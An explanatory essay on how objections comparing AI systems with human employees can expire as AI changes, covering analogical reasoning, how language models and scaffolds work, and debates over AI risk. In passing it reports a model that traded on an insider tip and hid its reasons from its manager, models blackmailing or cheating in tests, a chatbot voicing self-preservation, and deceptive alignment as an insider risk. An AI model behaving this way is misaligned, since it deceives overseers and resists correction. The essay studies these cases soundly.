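# Disanalogies that expire as AI systems change

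## Analogies, relevant differences and how language models work

People who want to predict how an AI system will behave often compare it with something they know better, such as a human employee, a company or an animal. Others reply that AI differs from the familiar thing in some way that matters. A difference offered as a reason to doubt the conclusion of a comparison is a disanalogy. An expiring disanalogy holds for the AI systems its author had in mind but stops holding because later systems differ. To judge such a disanalogy, a reader needs some idea of how arguments from analogy work and how a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its rivals, works.

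### The form of an analogical argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogical argument as one that reasons that because S is similar to T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q, T also has Q or some feature like it. S is the source, the better-known case, and T is the target, the case the conclusion is about. The premises never guarantee the conclusion. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that the other planets have inhabitants, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. Those similarities were real, but they did not settle whether the planets were inhabited.

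Reid's caution is typical of analogical arguments. Some are meant to show that a conclusion is probable, but many are meant only to show that an untested idea deserves a closer look. These modest arguments are harder to rebut, because pointing out that the conclusion is uncertain doesn't refute them.

The economist John Maynard Keynes, who published a treatise on probability in 1921, gave names to the parts. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities between source and target, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The philosopher Mary Hesse, in a book of 1966 on models and analogies in science, also used the term neutral analogy, for features of the source that the target may or may not share. The feature in dispute, Q, starts out there. Hesse set the parts side by side in a table of two columns. Bartha, in *Analogy in the natural sciences* (2015), reprints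 her simplest example, which somebody might draw up who wondered whether people live on the moon:

| Earth (source) | Moon (target) |
|---|---|
| spherical | spherical |
| atmosphere | no atmosphere |
| humans | ? |

Hesse read the table in two directions. Horizontal relations run across it and are the similarities or differences between the two things. Vertical relations run down a column and connect the features of one thing, usually as cause and effect. The question mark in the last row is hard to resolve from the horizontal relations alone, since there is one match and one mismatch. The vertical relation makes it easy, because people need air, so the missing atmosphere matters more than any similarity in shape.

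### Which differences matter

The natural way to weigh an analogy is to count similarities and differences. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance makes the conclusion more probable unless we know it to be irrelevant, and David Hume that every difference makes it less probable. On this rule, support for the conclusion rises with the number of known similarities and falls with the number of known differences. One problem is that the rule has no unit for counting. In Reid's analogy between Earth and the other planets, for example, the planets all orbit the sun and receive its light, which could count as one similarity or two.

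A worse problem is that the counting rule supports absurd conclusions. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out in 1964 that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same formal properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Each swan matches itself; if one matches a second, the second matches the first; and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. The same is true of congruent lines. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, so under the counting rule these similarities give some reason to expect congruent lines to gather in groups too. They actually give no reason to expect this, because they have nothing to do with why swans flock.

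An extra similarity can weaken an argument. In 1993 the planetary scientist Christopher McKay argued from microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes that simple life was possible on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than Mars did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold makes life less likely, so the closer match in temperature makes Mars today a worse candidate for life than ancient Mars.

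Hesse tried to build such considerations into her conditions for an acceptable argument. First, the two things must share observable features. Second, a causal relation in the source must connect those features to the feature being inferred. Third, the source's essential properties and causal relations must not be among the known differences between the two things (the negative analogy). Her example of the third condition is the analogy with fluid flow that guided the early theory of heat conduction. Physicists later discovered that heat, unlike a fluid in a pipe, is not conserved. Because conservation was central to the theory of fluids, Hesse held that the analogy had become unacceptable.

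The problem is the word "essential". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Hesse applied the condition to the analogy itself, regardless of the inference being drawn, when a difference can be essential to one inference and irrelevant to another. For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Someone might guess by analogy that, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. A flat figure and a solid are very different shapes, but the guess is correct, and the proof for rectangles indicates why the difference doesn't matter. That proof needs only the fact that the product of two positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The same fact holds for three numbers. For a box with sides *a*, *b* and *c*, the surface area fixes the sum of *ab*, *bc* and *ca*, and the square of the volume is their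 product. The volume is therefore largest when *ab*, *bc* and *ca* are equal, which makes the box a cube.

Bartha's 2010 articulation model turns this into a method. The reasoner first spells out how the known similarities are connected in the source to the feature to be carried over, then asks whether the same kind of connection could hold in the target. A difference that rules it out is a critical disanalogy. The rest of the negative analogy, however long, does not block the inference. Hesse's demand for a known cause is too strict, since a strong correlation may be enough. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and inferred a thirteenth, that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no mechanism that tied the twelve to the thirteenth, and he sensibly concluded, "Let the experiment be made."

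### The employee and the AI system

Suppose an accountant invents suppliers and pays their invoices into her own account. An employee like this, whose aims conflict with the firm's, can work against it for months before anyone notices. By analogy, an AI system working in the firm might do the same.

The source side of this comparison is well documented. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects cases from its members every two years, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 of them from 143 countries and territories. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. The report includes only frauds that someone caught and an examiner investigated, so its figures don't measure undetected frauds. They also cover only theft and enrichment, not sabotage or espionage.

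Some people who study security extend the idea of an insider to AI. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who abuses an organisation's trust in a way that could do harm, and they point out that the definition also fits AI if "entity" replaces "person". Human and AI insiders both have legitimate access to things the organisation values, and outsiders can manipulate either. Either may go wrong before or after joining the organisation. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* adds that AI models, like human insiders, may pursue a goal the organisation did not intend. Martin and Mercer cite an experiment in which a language model traded on an insider tip, although the company disapproved of insider trading, and then hid its reasons when it reported to its manager. They also warn that such behaviour need not involve a human-like intention to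 deceive.

Drawn up in Hesse's manner, with a column added for the standing of each row, the argument looks like this:

| Standing | Employee with conflicting aims (source) | AI system at work in the firm (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | has legitimate access to data, accounts or systems | has such access too |
| Known similarity | may pursue a goal the firm did not intend | may do so too, on evidence from research settings |
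| Known similarity | outsiders can manipulate or recruit her | outsiders can manipulate it |
| Known difference | acts directly on physical objects | acts mostly through other systems |
| Known difference | can face dismissal and prosecution | nobody has settled who answers for the harm |
| In dispute | chooses and carries out a series of actions | objection: it is not an agent |
| In dispute | learns on the job | objection: it does not learn after deployment |
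| In dispute | remembers what she did last month | objection: it has no persistent memory |
| Inferred similarity | can work against the firm for months | might be able to do so too |

Access and bad aims alone do not explain how the accountant keeps going for a year. She also carries out many connected steps on her own initiative: she registers a supplier, submits a small invoice, waits, and submits a larger one. She learns which payments need a second signature and which ones the auditor samples. She remembers what she has told to whom, so her story in June matches her story in March. These are the vertical relations in the left-hand column, and the disputed rows matter because the conclusion depends on them.

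Some evidence for the role of learning and memory in fraud comes from the relation between loss and length of service. In the cases ACFE collected, the median loss was $50,000 when the perpetrator had worked for the organisation for less than a year, $100,000 after one to five years, $138,000 after six to ten and $200,000 after more than ten. Martin and Mercer remark that employees learn and retain information over time, and we would expect losses to rise with service if perpetrators used that information. But people who stay longer also tend to be promoted and gain more access. Owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, against $50,000 for ordinary employees, so the figures cannot separate the effect of what a long-serving fraudster knows from the effect of the access her position gives her.

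Each of the three objections is that an AI system lacks one of these capacities. The first is that it is not an agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards an outcome. A forum commenter, hmartyb, made this objection to the comparison with insiders: "AI is not an employee with agency, it is a tool". The second is that a model does not change with experience once its developer has released it, so it never gets to know the firm as the accountant does. The third is that it keeps nothing from one session to use in the next, so it cannot maintain a plan or a cover story. Any of these objections, if sound, would be a good candidate for a critical disanalogy.

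Martin and Mercer call physicality a significant differentiator "at least, for now", and they made the same point, with the same qualification, in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for RUSI, the British defence and security think tank. An AI system's lack of hands might be decisive in an argument about sabotage at a chemical plant, but it has no bearing on one about invoice fraud, which needs no hands. The difference in accountability may strengthen the conclusion. The threat of dismissal or prosecution presumably restrains some people who would otherwise steal, and if nothing comparable restrains an AI system, the employee poses the smaller risk.

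### How a language model works

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. After "Please pay the attached", a model might give "invoice" a probability of 0.6, "bill" 0.1, and every other token much less. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text until the reply is complete.

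The context and the weights determine the probabilities. The context is the text the model receives when it is used, which includes its instructions, any documents the user supplies, the conversation so far and the model's own earlier output. Its maximum length varies from model to model. The weights are the numbers in the model's neural network that fix how it turns a context into probabilities. A large model has many billions of them. Two employees of a firm who consult the same model at the same moment get different answers because their contexts differ, even though the weights are identical.

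Training sets the model's weights, which begin as random numbers. The training program runs the model on a passage from a very large collection of text, looks up which token came next, and computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.61, and a probability of 0.8 gives about 0.22. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over an enormous number of passages. The resulting model is good at continuing text of all kinds but not yet much use as an assistant, so developers train it further on examples of good replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

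In another stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, something scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score, or reward, may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. It may also come from people's judgments of the replies, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Martin and Mercer list among the methods for making models honest, helpful and harmless. Agentic training is reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, where the reward depends on the outcome. The model might search through files, edit several of them and run a program before it receives any score.

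Deployment is the release of a trained model for use. In ordinary use the weights don't change, so the thousandth conversation uses the same weights as the first. The context is new for each session and contains whatever the user and the surrounding software put into it.

That surrounding software is called the scaffold. It is ordinary code, written by programmers, that gives a model tools, runs its actions and returns the results. A model by itself only emits text. Suppose a firm wants a model to handle its invoices. The scaffold adds to the context a description of the available tools, including a search of the supplier database and a form for scheduling payments. The model writes a search request in an agreed format. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the search, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The model may then write a request to schedule a payment. The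 loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or the scaffold stops it at a limit the firm has set.

The right-hand column of the employee table describes the whole system, meaning the weights, the context, the scaffold and the access the firm has granted. "The model does not do this" and "the system does not do this" are therefore different claims, and anyone who objects to the comparison has to say which one they mean.

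## How an objection can be true when made and false later

Physicists gave up the comparison of heat with a fluid because they learned more about heat, not because heat changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another comparison that ended this way. An atom gives off light only at certain frequencies, which appear as separate lines when a prism spreads the light out. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tiny tuning forks and searched the lines for the regular pattern of frequencies that a vibrating object produces. Quantum theory eventually explained the lines in an entirely different way. The light from hydrogen had not changed, so someone who doubted the tuning fork comparison in 1870 was right then and would still be right today.

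AI itself changes, as well as our knowledge of it. A claim that AI differs from an employee in some respect can be true when made and false two years later because engineers have built other systems. A model from 2018 still has the same weights and makes the same mistakes, but people use "AI" for whatever systems exist when they speak, much as a firm's staff use "our accountant" for whoever holds the post. "Our accountant doesn't speak Spanish" can be true for years and become false when a new accountant starts.

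Three dates matter: when somebody last checked, when the speaker makes the statement, and when a listener relies on it. If the new accountant started after the speaker made the statement but before the listener relied on it, the statement was true when made and false later, like an expiring disanalogy. If she started before the speaker made it, the statement was already false, though the speaker may have had honest evidence for it, perhaps from meeting the old accountant last spring. Other statements stay true whoever has the job, such as "our accountant can't be in two places at once". One difference between employees and AI systems that will probably last is that anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them exactly, while nobody can copy a person.

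A small change of wording is often enough to turn a sound finding into a statement that expires. Suppose a researcher tests the leading models of one year and finds that they lack some ability P. Her accurate report is "the systems of this date lack P". Readers shorten it to "AI lacks P", which sounds like "whales lack gills". The sentence about whales will still be true next year because whales inherit their anatomy from other whales. AI systems share a name and some methods, but their developers often try to give the next system the ability that the last one lacked. The experiment therefore doesn't support the shortened sentence, which also omits the date that a later reader would need to check it.

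### Generalising from the machines one has seen

This mistake is older than AI research. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) listed things people said no machine could ever do, such as learn from experience, make mistakes, enjoy strawberries and cream or do something really new. He noticed that people seldom supported these claims, and he thought they were generalising from the machines they had met. A man sees thousands of machines in his lifetime, all ugly, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one. He concludes, mostly without noticing, that machines have to be like that. Turing compared this with English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

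Turing also thought that many limitations of the machines of his day came from their very small storage. He measured a machine's storage capacity by the logarithm, to base two, of the number of states it can be in. A wheel with three positions has a capacity of about 1.6. The computer then running at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000, but until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare. A machine with few possible states cannot do many different things, so Turing took the complaint that machines show little variety of behaviour as another way of saying that they have little storage.

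Turing then predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to programme computers with a storage capacity of about a billion bits, some 6,000 times that of the Manchester machine, to do well at the imitation game. In this game an interrogator puts typed questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected the average interrogator to have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

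Turing thought storage mattered so much because digital computers are universal. Given enough storage and speed and the right programme, a single digital computer can imitate any machine that moves between definite states. He could therefore set aside whether "the computers at present available" would do well at the imitation game and ask whether any imaginable computer would. He was appealing to machines nobody had built, but he had named the quantity that had to grow and explained why its growth would matter. The argument still had a gap, because universality does not show that anyone will find a programme that plays the game well.

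One objection on his list came from Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Many people have read this as a claim about machines in general, but Douglas Hartree, a physicist who worked with early computers, read it more narrowly when he quoted it in 1949. He wrote that it did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself", but that "it did not seem" that the machines built or planned "at the time" could do so.

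Turing agreed entirely, and noted that Hartree had claimed only that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to believe Babbage's Engine had the property, not that the Engine lacked it. Turing thought it quite possible that the Engine did have the property in a sense, because its design was universal, and with enough storage and speed a suitable programme could have made it mimic a machine that thinks for itself.

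Hartree's wording avoids two errors. "At the time" limits the sentence to the machines of one period, so no later machine can make it false. "It did not seem" allows that those machines could do more than anyone had found out. People can still easily mistake an undiscovered ability for a missing one when they test language models. A model may fail a test because nobody has yet found the instructions or written the scaffold that would bring the ability out. If somebody later does, only our knowledge of the model has changed, as with the atoms and their spectral lines.

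### Old failures cited as current

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, collected cases from his own field, natural language processing, in which researchers implied that the best systems were much less capable than they were. One concerns SQuAD, a test in which a system reads a passage and answers questions about it. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a simple program could add material to the passages that fooled many of the leading systems but not people. Those systems had learned the task from scratch. Soon afterwards developers began to pretrain models on a great deal of general text before training them on the particular task. Scores on the altered passages, measured by how far a system's answers overlapped with the correct ones (F1), then rose quickly.

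| Model | Year | Original passages | Altered passages, first version | Altered passages, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described the systems of their time. In a prizewinning 2020 paper, for example, Tal Linzen cited it to support his claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably, and unlike humans, on unfamiliar kinds of cases. The experiment was sound, but by 2020 better systems had replaced the ones it tested.

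The table still shows a weakness, though. On the first altered version, the 2017 system scored 42 points lower than on the original passages, and the 2019 model scored 20 points lower. A careful critic in 2020 could have said that misleading material still hurt good systems, but about half as much as it had three years earlier. Bowman knew of no results on these passages from the newest models of 2021, so he could not say how much of the weakness was left.

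Delays of this kind are normal. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None of them examined a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which Google released in autumn 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. At another conference late that year, it was two years. Ten papers are a small sample, and Bowman grants that some of the delay is justified, since careful analysis takes time and an older model lets researchers check that they can reproduce earlier results. But anyone who reads such a literature ends up comparing the successes of the newest systems with the weaknesses of older ones.

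Similar models can differ greatly in ability. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". On one test of these sentences, BERT scored slightly worse than chance. DeBERTa, a 2020 model that programmers can use in nearly the same way, scored 96%. A researcher who had already written software to analyse BERT could probably have run it on DeBERTa with no changes.

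Bowman points out in a footnote that developers deliberately reproduce the successes of one generation of models in the next and try to avoid repeating its failures. Reports of what a model can do therefore tend to stay true of its successors, while reports of what it can't do tend to go out of date. This is a reason to be especially careful with disanalogies based on something AI can't do.

Some reports of failure are misleading from the start because researchers built the test entirely from questions that a particular model got wrong. Any model that makes errors would score zero on a test made from its own errors. A careful person could also score zero on questions where people reasonably disagree, if she happened to be in the minority each time. Yet Bowman found papers that used scores on such tests to support general claims, for example, that language models ignore negation.

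Researchers also make the reverse mistake and treat a claim about what is possible in principle as a defect of current models. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts this argument on the assumption that meaning is a relation between language and something outside it. The argument applies to every text-only system, however large or skilful. Two other researchers cited it as a reason for a new technique for training language models, but a model trained with their technique still learns from text alone. If Bender and Koller are right, no such technique can help. However, their argument doesn't settle whether a system that also learns from images can learn meaning. The difference they describe could therefore remain between people and text-only models but no longer hold between people and AI in general.

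Bowman argues that understating what AI systems can do is harmful, partly because it makes people who run harmful systems less likely to heed researchers' warnings. Suppose a firm uses a model to screen job applications. Researchers tell its managers that the model doesn't understand language, but the managers can see that it does what they want. When the same researchers correctly warn them that the model treats women unfairly, the managers have less reason to listen. Bowman also worries that people who underestimate current systems will be slow to prepare for more capable ones, which he believes could do damage on a much larger scale. He doesn't excuse hype either, and criticises a 2018 paper that claimed human-level machine translation on weak grounds.

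He proposes that anyone who describes a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the best available, and whether the testers designed the test to trick that model or one like it. This would prevent most of the cases he collected. It cannot prevent an accurate report from going out of date, because nobody writing in 2021 could compare a model with those of 2026.

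### The reply that future systems will differ

Anyone can check a claim about existing systems by testing a newer model. Claims about systems that don't exist yet are much harder to settle. Because some objections expire, people can easily dismiss any objection by replying that future systems will differ.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) consider the objection that current systems are fairly simple mathematical objects, that developers improve them mostly by adding data, and that this doesn't look like a way to get systems that repeatedly improve themselves. They answer that "new possibilities could immediately create a self-improving system", but they don't name any. They also remark that many things AI does now would have seemed impossible a generation ago. That is true, but it shows only that some objections have expired and doesn't help identify which of today's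 will.

Sceptics also appeal to the future. The survey quotes some who think advanced AI will be so unlike present systems that work on its safety is impossible for now. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared proposing specific safety mechanisms to trying to engineer airbags before anyone has thought of cars. So the claim that future systems will differ can support either preparing now or waiting. To choose between them, we would need to know how the systems will differ.

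Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the most forceful complaint about such arguments in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and they are responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Barnett and his co-authors concede that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist, but they ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems. They call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict that AI with today's command of language would be easy to make friendly, and that when it was, the two claimed their theory had always been compatible with this.

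Barnett and colleagues imagine a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She may be generous, or she may be planning to poison everyone. The cookies fit both stories, but nobody believes the second without specific evidence. Similarly, it would be absurd for our accountant's firm to treat every year of correct invoices as a sign of cleverly hidden fraud, but no sensible firm stops auditing after a clean year. Firms can learn from the fraud examiners' cases how long such thefts tend to last. Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI, so it is harder to say how much reassurance a clean year should give.

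Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make a milder case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They describe catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, as a speculative risk. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements removed the doubt. More observation would do little to settle the chance of a nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor think misalignment is like the asteroid because the true risk may be zero and research can test the assumptions behind the argument for it.

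They doubt those assumptions mainly because organisations don't give a system important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything bigger.

This is a real reason, but it depends on the trial period resembling what comes later. The accountant who invents suppliers also had a trial period, and her good record in it is part of how she came to control the accounts. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay discusses the same worry as deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well in tests and does harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model, which no employer can do with an accountant, and they can use other AI systems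 to help detect deception. How well those methods work is an empirical question that will need checking again for each new kind of system.

On the opposite view, we can learn little about advanced systems from current ones. Yudkowsky and Soares, as Barnett and colleagues quote them, give two reasons. Developers repeatedly train chatbots to sound friendly, so a friendly manner is weak evidence about what is going on inside. And engineers can test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower people, but their methods have to work on one that is strong enough to do so. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, an online response to Barnett and his co-authors, also suggests that an AI may not try to escape if it doesn't know it could.

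In another online debate, a participant went further and dismissed the shared label "AI" as a red herring. He argued that the relevant evidence is how powerful, generally intelligent systems behave, and that humans are the only known example. Since humans deceive and scheme, he thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who says such an AI would not. His opponent replied that humans also tend to care about one another and have not destroyed the world, so the same example could support the opposite conclusion. The opponent asked for a mechanism, present in both people and the future AI, that would produce deception and scheming. This amounts to asking for Hesse's vertical relation, and without it the human example is no better a guide to future AI than the language models it was meant to replace.

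Some of these reasons can be tested now. If opportunity changes behaviour, researchers can give present models what looks like an opportunity and see what they do. Defenders of the gloomier theories also point out that whether a prediction is testable depends on which rival prediction it is compared with. The prediction, made years ago, that AI would become capable and agent-like could have failed, and it conflicted with the view that AI would remain a tool, but it was compatible with the view that capable agents would be harmless. The complaint by Barnett and colleagues is therefore strongest against the claim that such agents will be harmful, although the rival forecast of harmless agents is just as hard to test in advance.

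The reply that "future systems will differ" is acceptable when it comes with a reason to expect the particular change, for example that developers profit from it or that only a lack of storage prevents it. The fact that present systems lack P is some evidence that the next ones will too, but it is weak evidence when many people are working to supply P. An objector who is talking about the future then has to explain why those people will fail or why their success won't matter.

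Narayanan and Kapoor try to meet this demand. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that many limits on its power lie outside the technology, in institutions and in the time people need to adapt. An AI that improved its own design would not remove those limits. They conclude that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic readers are to their view.

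AI as Normal Technology repeats two predictions that could prove false. Without them, its thesis might look as untestable as the ones it criticises, because no announcement of a new model can affect it. The paper predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the forecasters work in teams with simple software. It argues that huge amounts of computation help little in forecasting, unlike in chess, so a trained team can already get close to the accuracy that the available information allows.

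Naming a date can sharpen this kind of dispute, as one online exchange shows. A critic complained that people who worry about AI still talk as if it consisted of agents, when large language models (LLMs) "don't work that way". Someone replied that the leading companies were deliberately making the models more agentic, because an AI that can work on its own is worth more than a chatbot. The critic answered that this would not make them agents in the old sense, because fundamentally they do not optimise for a goal. The other person asked whether "LLMs do not optimize for a goal" would still be a valid objection in 2030, and added that if so, the two of them had very different ideas of how progress would go. The critic agreed that they did.

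By the end, one of them had given a commercial reason to expect the change, and the other had said the difference would last until at least 2030. Neither said what a language model would have to do to count as optimising for a goal, so in 2030 they could look at the same systems and still disagree.

### Similarities expire too

The similarities that an analogy relies on can also lapse when the systems change. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, which took a long time to spread through the economy. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay written in reply, grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually "at first", but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI, once it exists, will be slow to spread. Whichever side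 is right, a slow start is evidence about the systems adopted so far. Inferring from it that AI will always spread slowly is the same mistake as inferring from BERT that AI can't interpret pronouns.

Another similarity matters more for the comparison with an employee. Barnett and colleagues argue that when language models blackmail, cheat or flatter in tests and in use, they behave in recognisably human ways, which suggests to them that the models' motives are human rather than alien. If they are right, the likely explanation is that models learn from a vast amount of human writing. Agentic training rewards outcomes even if a person would not have reached them in the same way, so a model shaped more by such training might resemble people less. What firms know about human fraud would then be a poorer guide to the model's behaviour.

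Changes of this kind can support either alarm or reassurance. Early language models often ignored users' requests, which made them worse than employees in that respect. Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models had become far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and corrected it. If so, an alarming difference had narrowed. It could widen again if later systems followed instructions less reliably, so a claim that a difference has gone needs a date as much as the original objection did.

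Other changes make the comparison too reassuring. An accountant can enter perhaps a few dozen invoices in a day, and the firm's auditor decides how many to sample with that in mind. The same sampling works well enough for an AI system that handles invoices at that rate. But people can copy and speed up computer models, and Bowman expects this to let the models act in very unhuman ways even when they are only about as capable as a person. If the firm runs a thousand copies overnight, the pace of work becomes a difference rather than a similarity, and an auditor who still samples the same number of invoices will leave nearly all of them unchecked.

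## The objection that language models are not agents

The claim that language models are not agents was strongest between 2020 and 2023, when the best-known models had learned mostly by predicting text. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that it didn't seem to have goals beyond completing text. He compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus developed a similar idea in an online essay, *Simulators*, which the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed in January 2023.

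Janus compared a model that has learned to predict text to the laws of physics, and the characters in its output to the things that obey those laws. Janus called the model a simulator and its characters simulacra. The laws of physics govern both a burglar climbing a wall and a stone falling off it, but they don't have the burglar's goal of getting in. A language model can likewise write the burglar's plan in one paragraph and the detective's in the next without having either character's goals.

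The argument depends on how prediction training works. The passages a model trains on are already written, and its output doesn't change them. If the model gives a high probability to "send the money", no money moves, and the next token is still the one the author wrote. This training never rewards a model for causing anything, so it gives no reason to expect the model to have preferences about the effects of its output. The passages also come from people who wanted incompatible things, so no single aim would help to predict them all.

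Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied this idea to chatbots. They describe how a developer can build one from a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. The software starts the context with a short script that describes a helpful assistant and shows a few lines of its conversation. It then adds the user's message and runs the model, and the most probable continuation is whatever such an assistant would write. If the conversation drifts towards a love story, the role the model plays changes too. They conclude that a chatbot "acts, but it doesn't act for itself".

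Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot "thinks of" an object, and a user asks yes-or-no questions until she gives up. The chatbot then names an object that fits all its answers. If she regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, whereas a person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time. They infer that the chatbot never commits to one object, or to one character, and only narrows the range of candidates as the text grows. They add in a footnote that this shortcoming is easy to overcome, for instance by having the model record an object in notes hidden from the user. Later "reasoning" models do write such notes before they reply, but the object stays fixed only if the software keeps the notes in the context.

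### The comparisons it was meant to block

Before language models became capable, people who worried about advanced AI argued mostly about a few imagined designs. An agent pursues a goal without further instruction, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next one, and an oracle answers questions. In Astral Codex Ten's example, the agent sets out to stop global warming, the genie writes an angry letter to the coal industry when told to, and the oracle offers a plan when asked. Janus held that models like GPT were none of these. Janus also thought the existing label "tool AI" described them poorly, because developers make a tool for a particular use and training a model on prediction doesn't fit it to any.

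The comparison with an agent mattered most because the best-known arguments that AI is dangerous start from it. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, since both help it reach the goal. If a language model has no goal, this argument doesn't apply to the model itself, though it may still apply to a character the model simulates.

Shanahan and colleagues focused more on the comparison with people. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his if it had to pick one. From a person, that sentence would be evidence of a wish to live, which would also affect how the person acted in other situations. Shanahan and colleagues attribute it to the training text, in which nearly everyone who writes "I" is human and wants to go on living. The sentence is therefore weak evidence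 about how the system would behave elsewhere.

They did not think this made chatbots safe. If a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, what it does in a role has real effects, and someone who has lost money to it would find little consolation in learning that it was only playing a part. This matters a great deal for the firm with the dishonest accountant, because the behaviour could be just as harmful even if the role-play view is right about what lies behind it.

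They also restricted their claims to base models. They wrote that it was unclear how far the role-play view survives reinforcement learning, and that the distinction between the simulator and its characters might start to break down. They cited an experiment by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which some forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots more likely to express a desire for self-preservation, though they thought it was still unwise to take that desire literally. Anyone who cites their paper against a 2026 model has to address this restriction, because developers have since relied much more heavily on reinforcement learning.

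### The loop between model and tools

AI researchers commonly use "agent" for software that observes an environment and acts on it in a closed loop, as Shanahan and colleagues note. A language model becomes an agent in this sense when a scaffold lets it observe and act in such a loop.

Suppose the firm's system receives a $2,400 invoice from a company called Harlow Paper. It searches the supplier database for that name, and the scaffold adds the result, "no match", to the context. Before the search, the model might well have scheduled the payment. Now it is much less likely to, because in the text it learned from, people who find no record of a supplier rarely pay its invoice right away. Instead, the model writes an email to the purchasing department, and the scaffold sends it.

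The weights are the same throughout, but the context comes from different sources than in prediction training, where every token came from an author who had finished writing. Part of the context now comes from the firm's database in response to the model's own request, and the next part will come from whoever answers the email. The purchasing department receives a real email even if the model is still playing a careful clerk.

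Developers had begun to build such loops before the objection appeared in academic writing. By May 2023, as Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge, researchers had connected models to calculators, calendars and websites. Anyone with access to a capable model could write a scaffold for it. The claim that language models don't take actions was therefore true of one way of using them, and it could become false without any change in the models.

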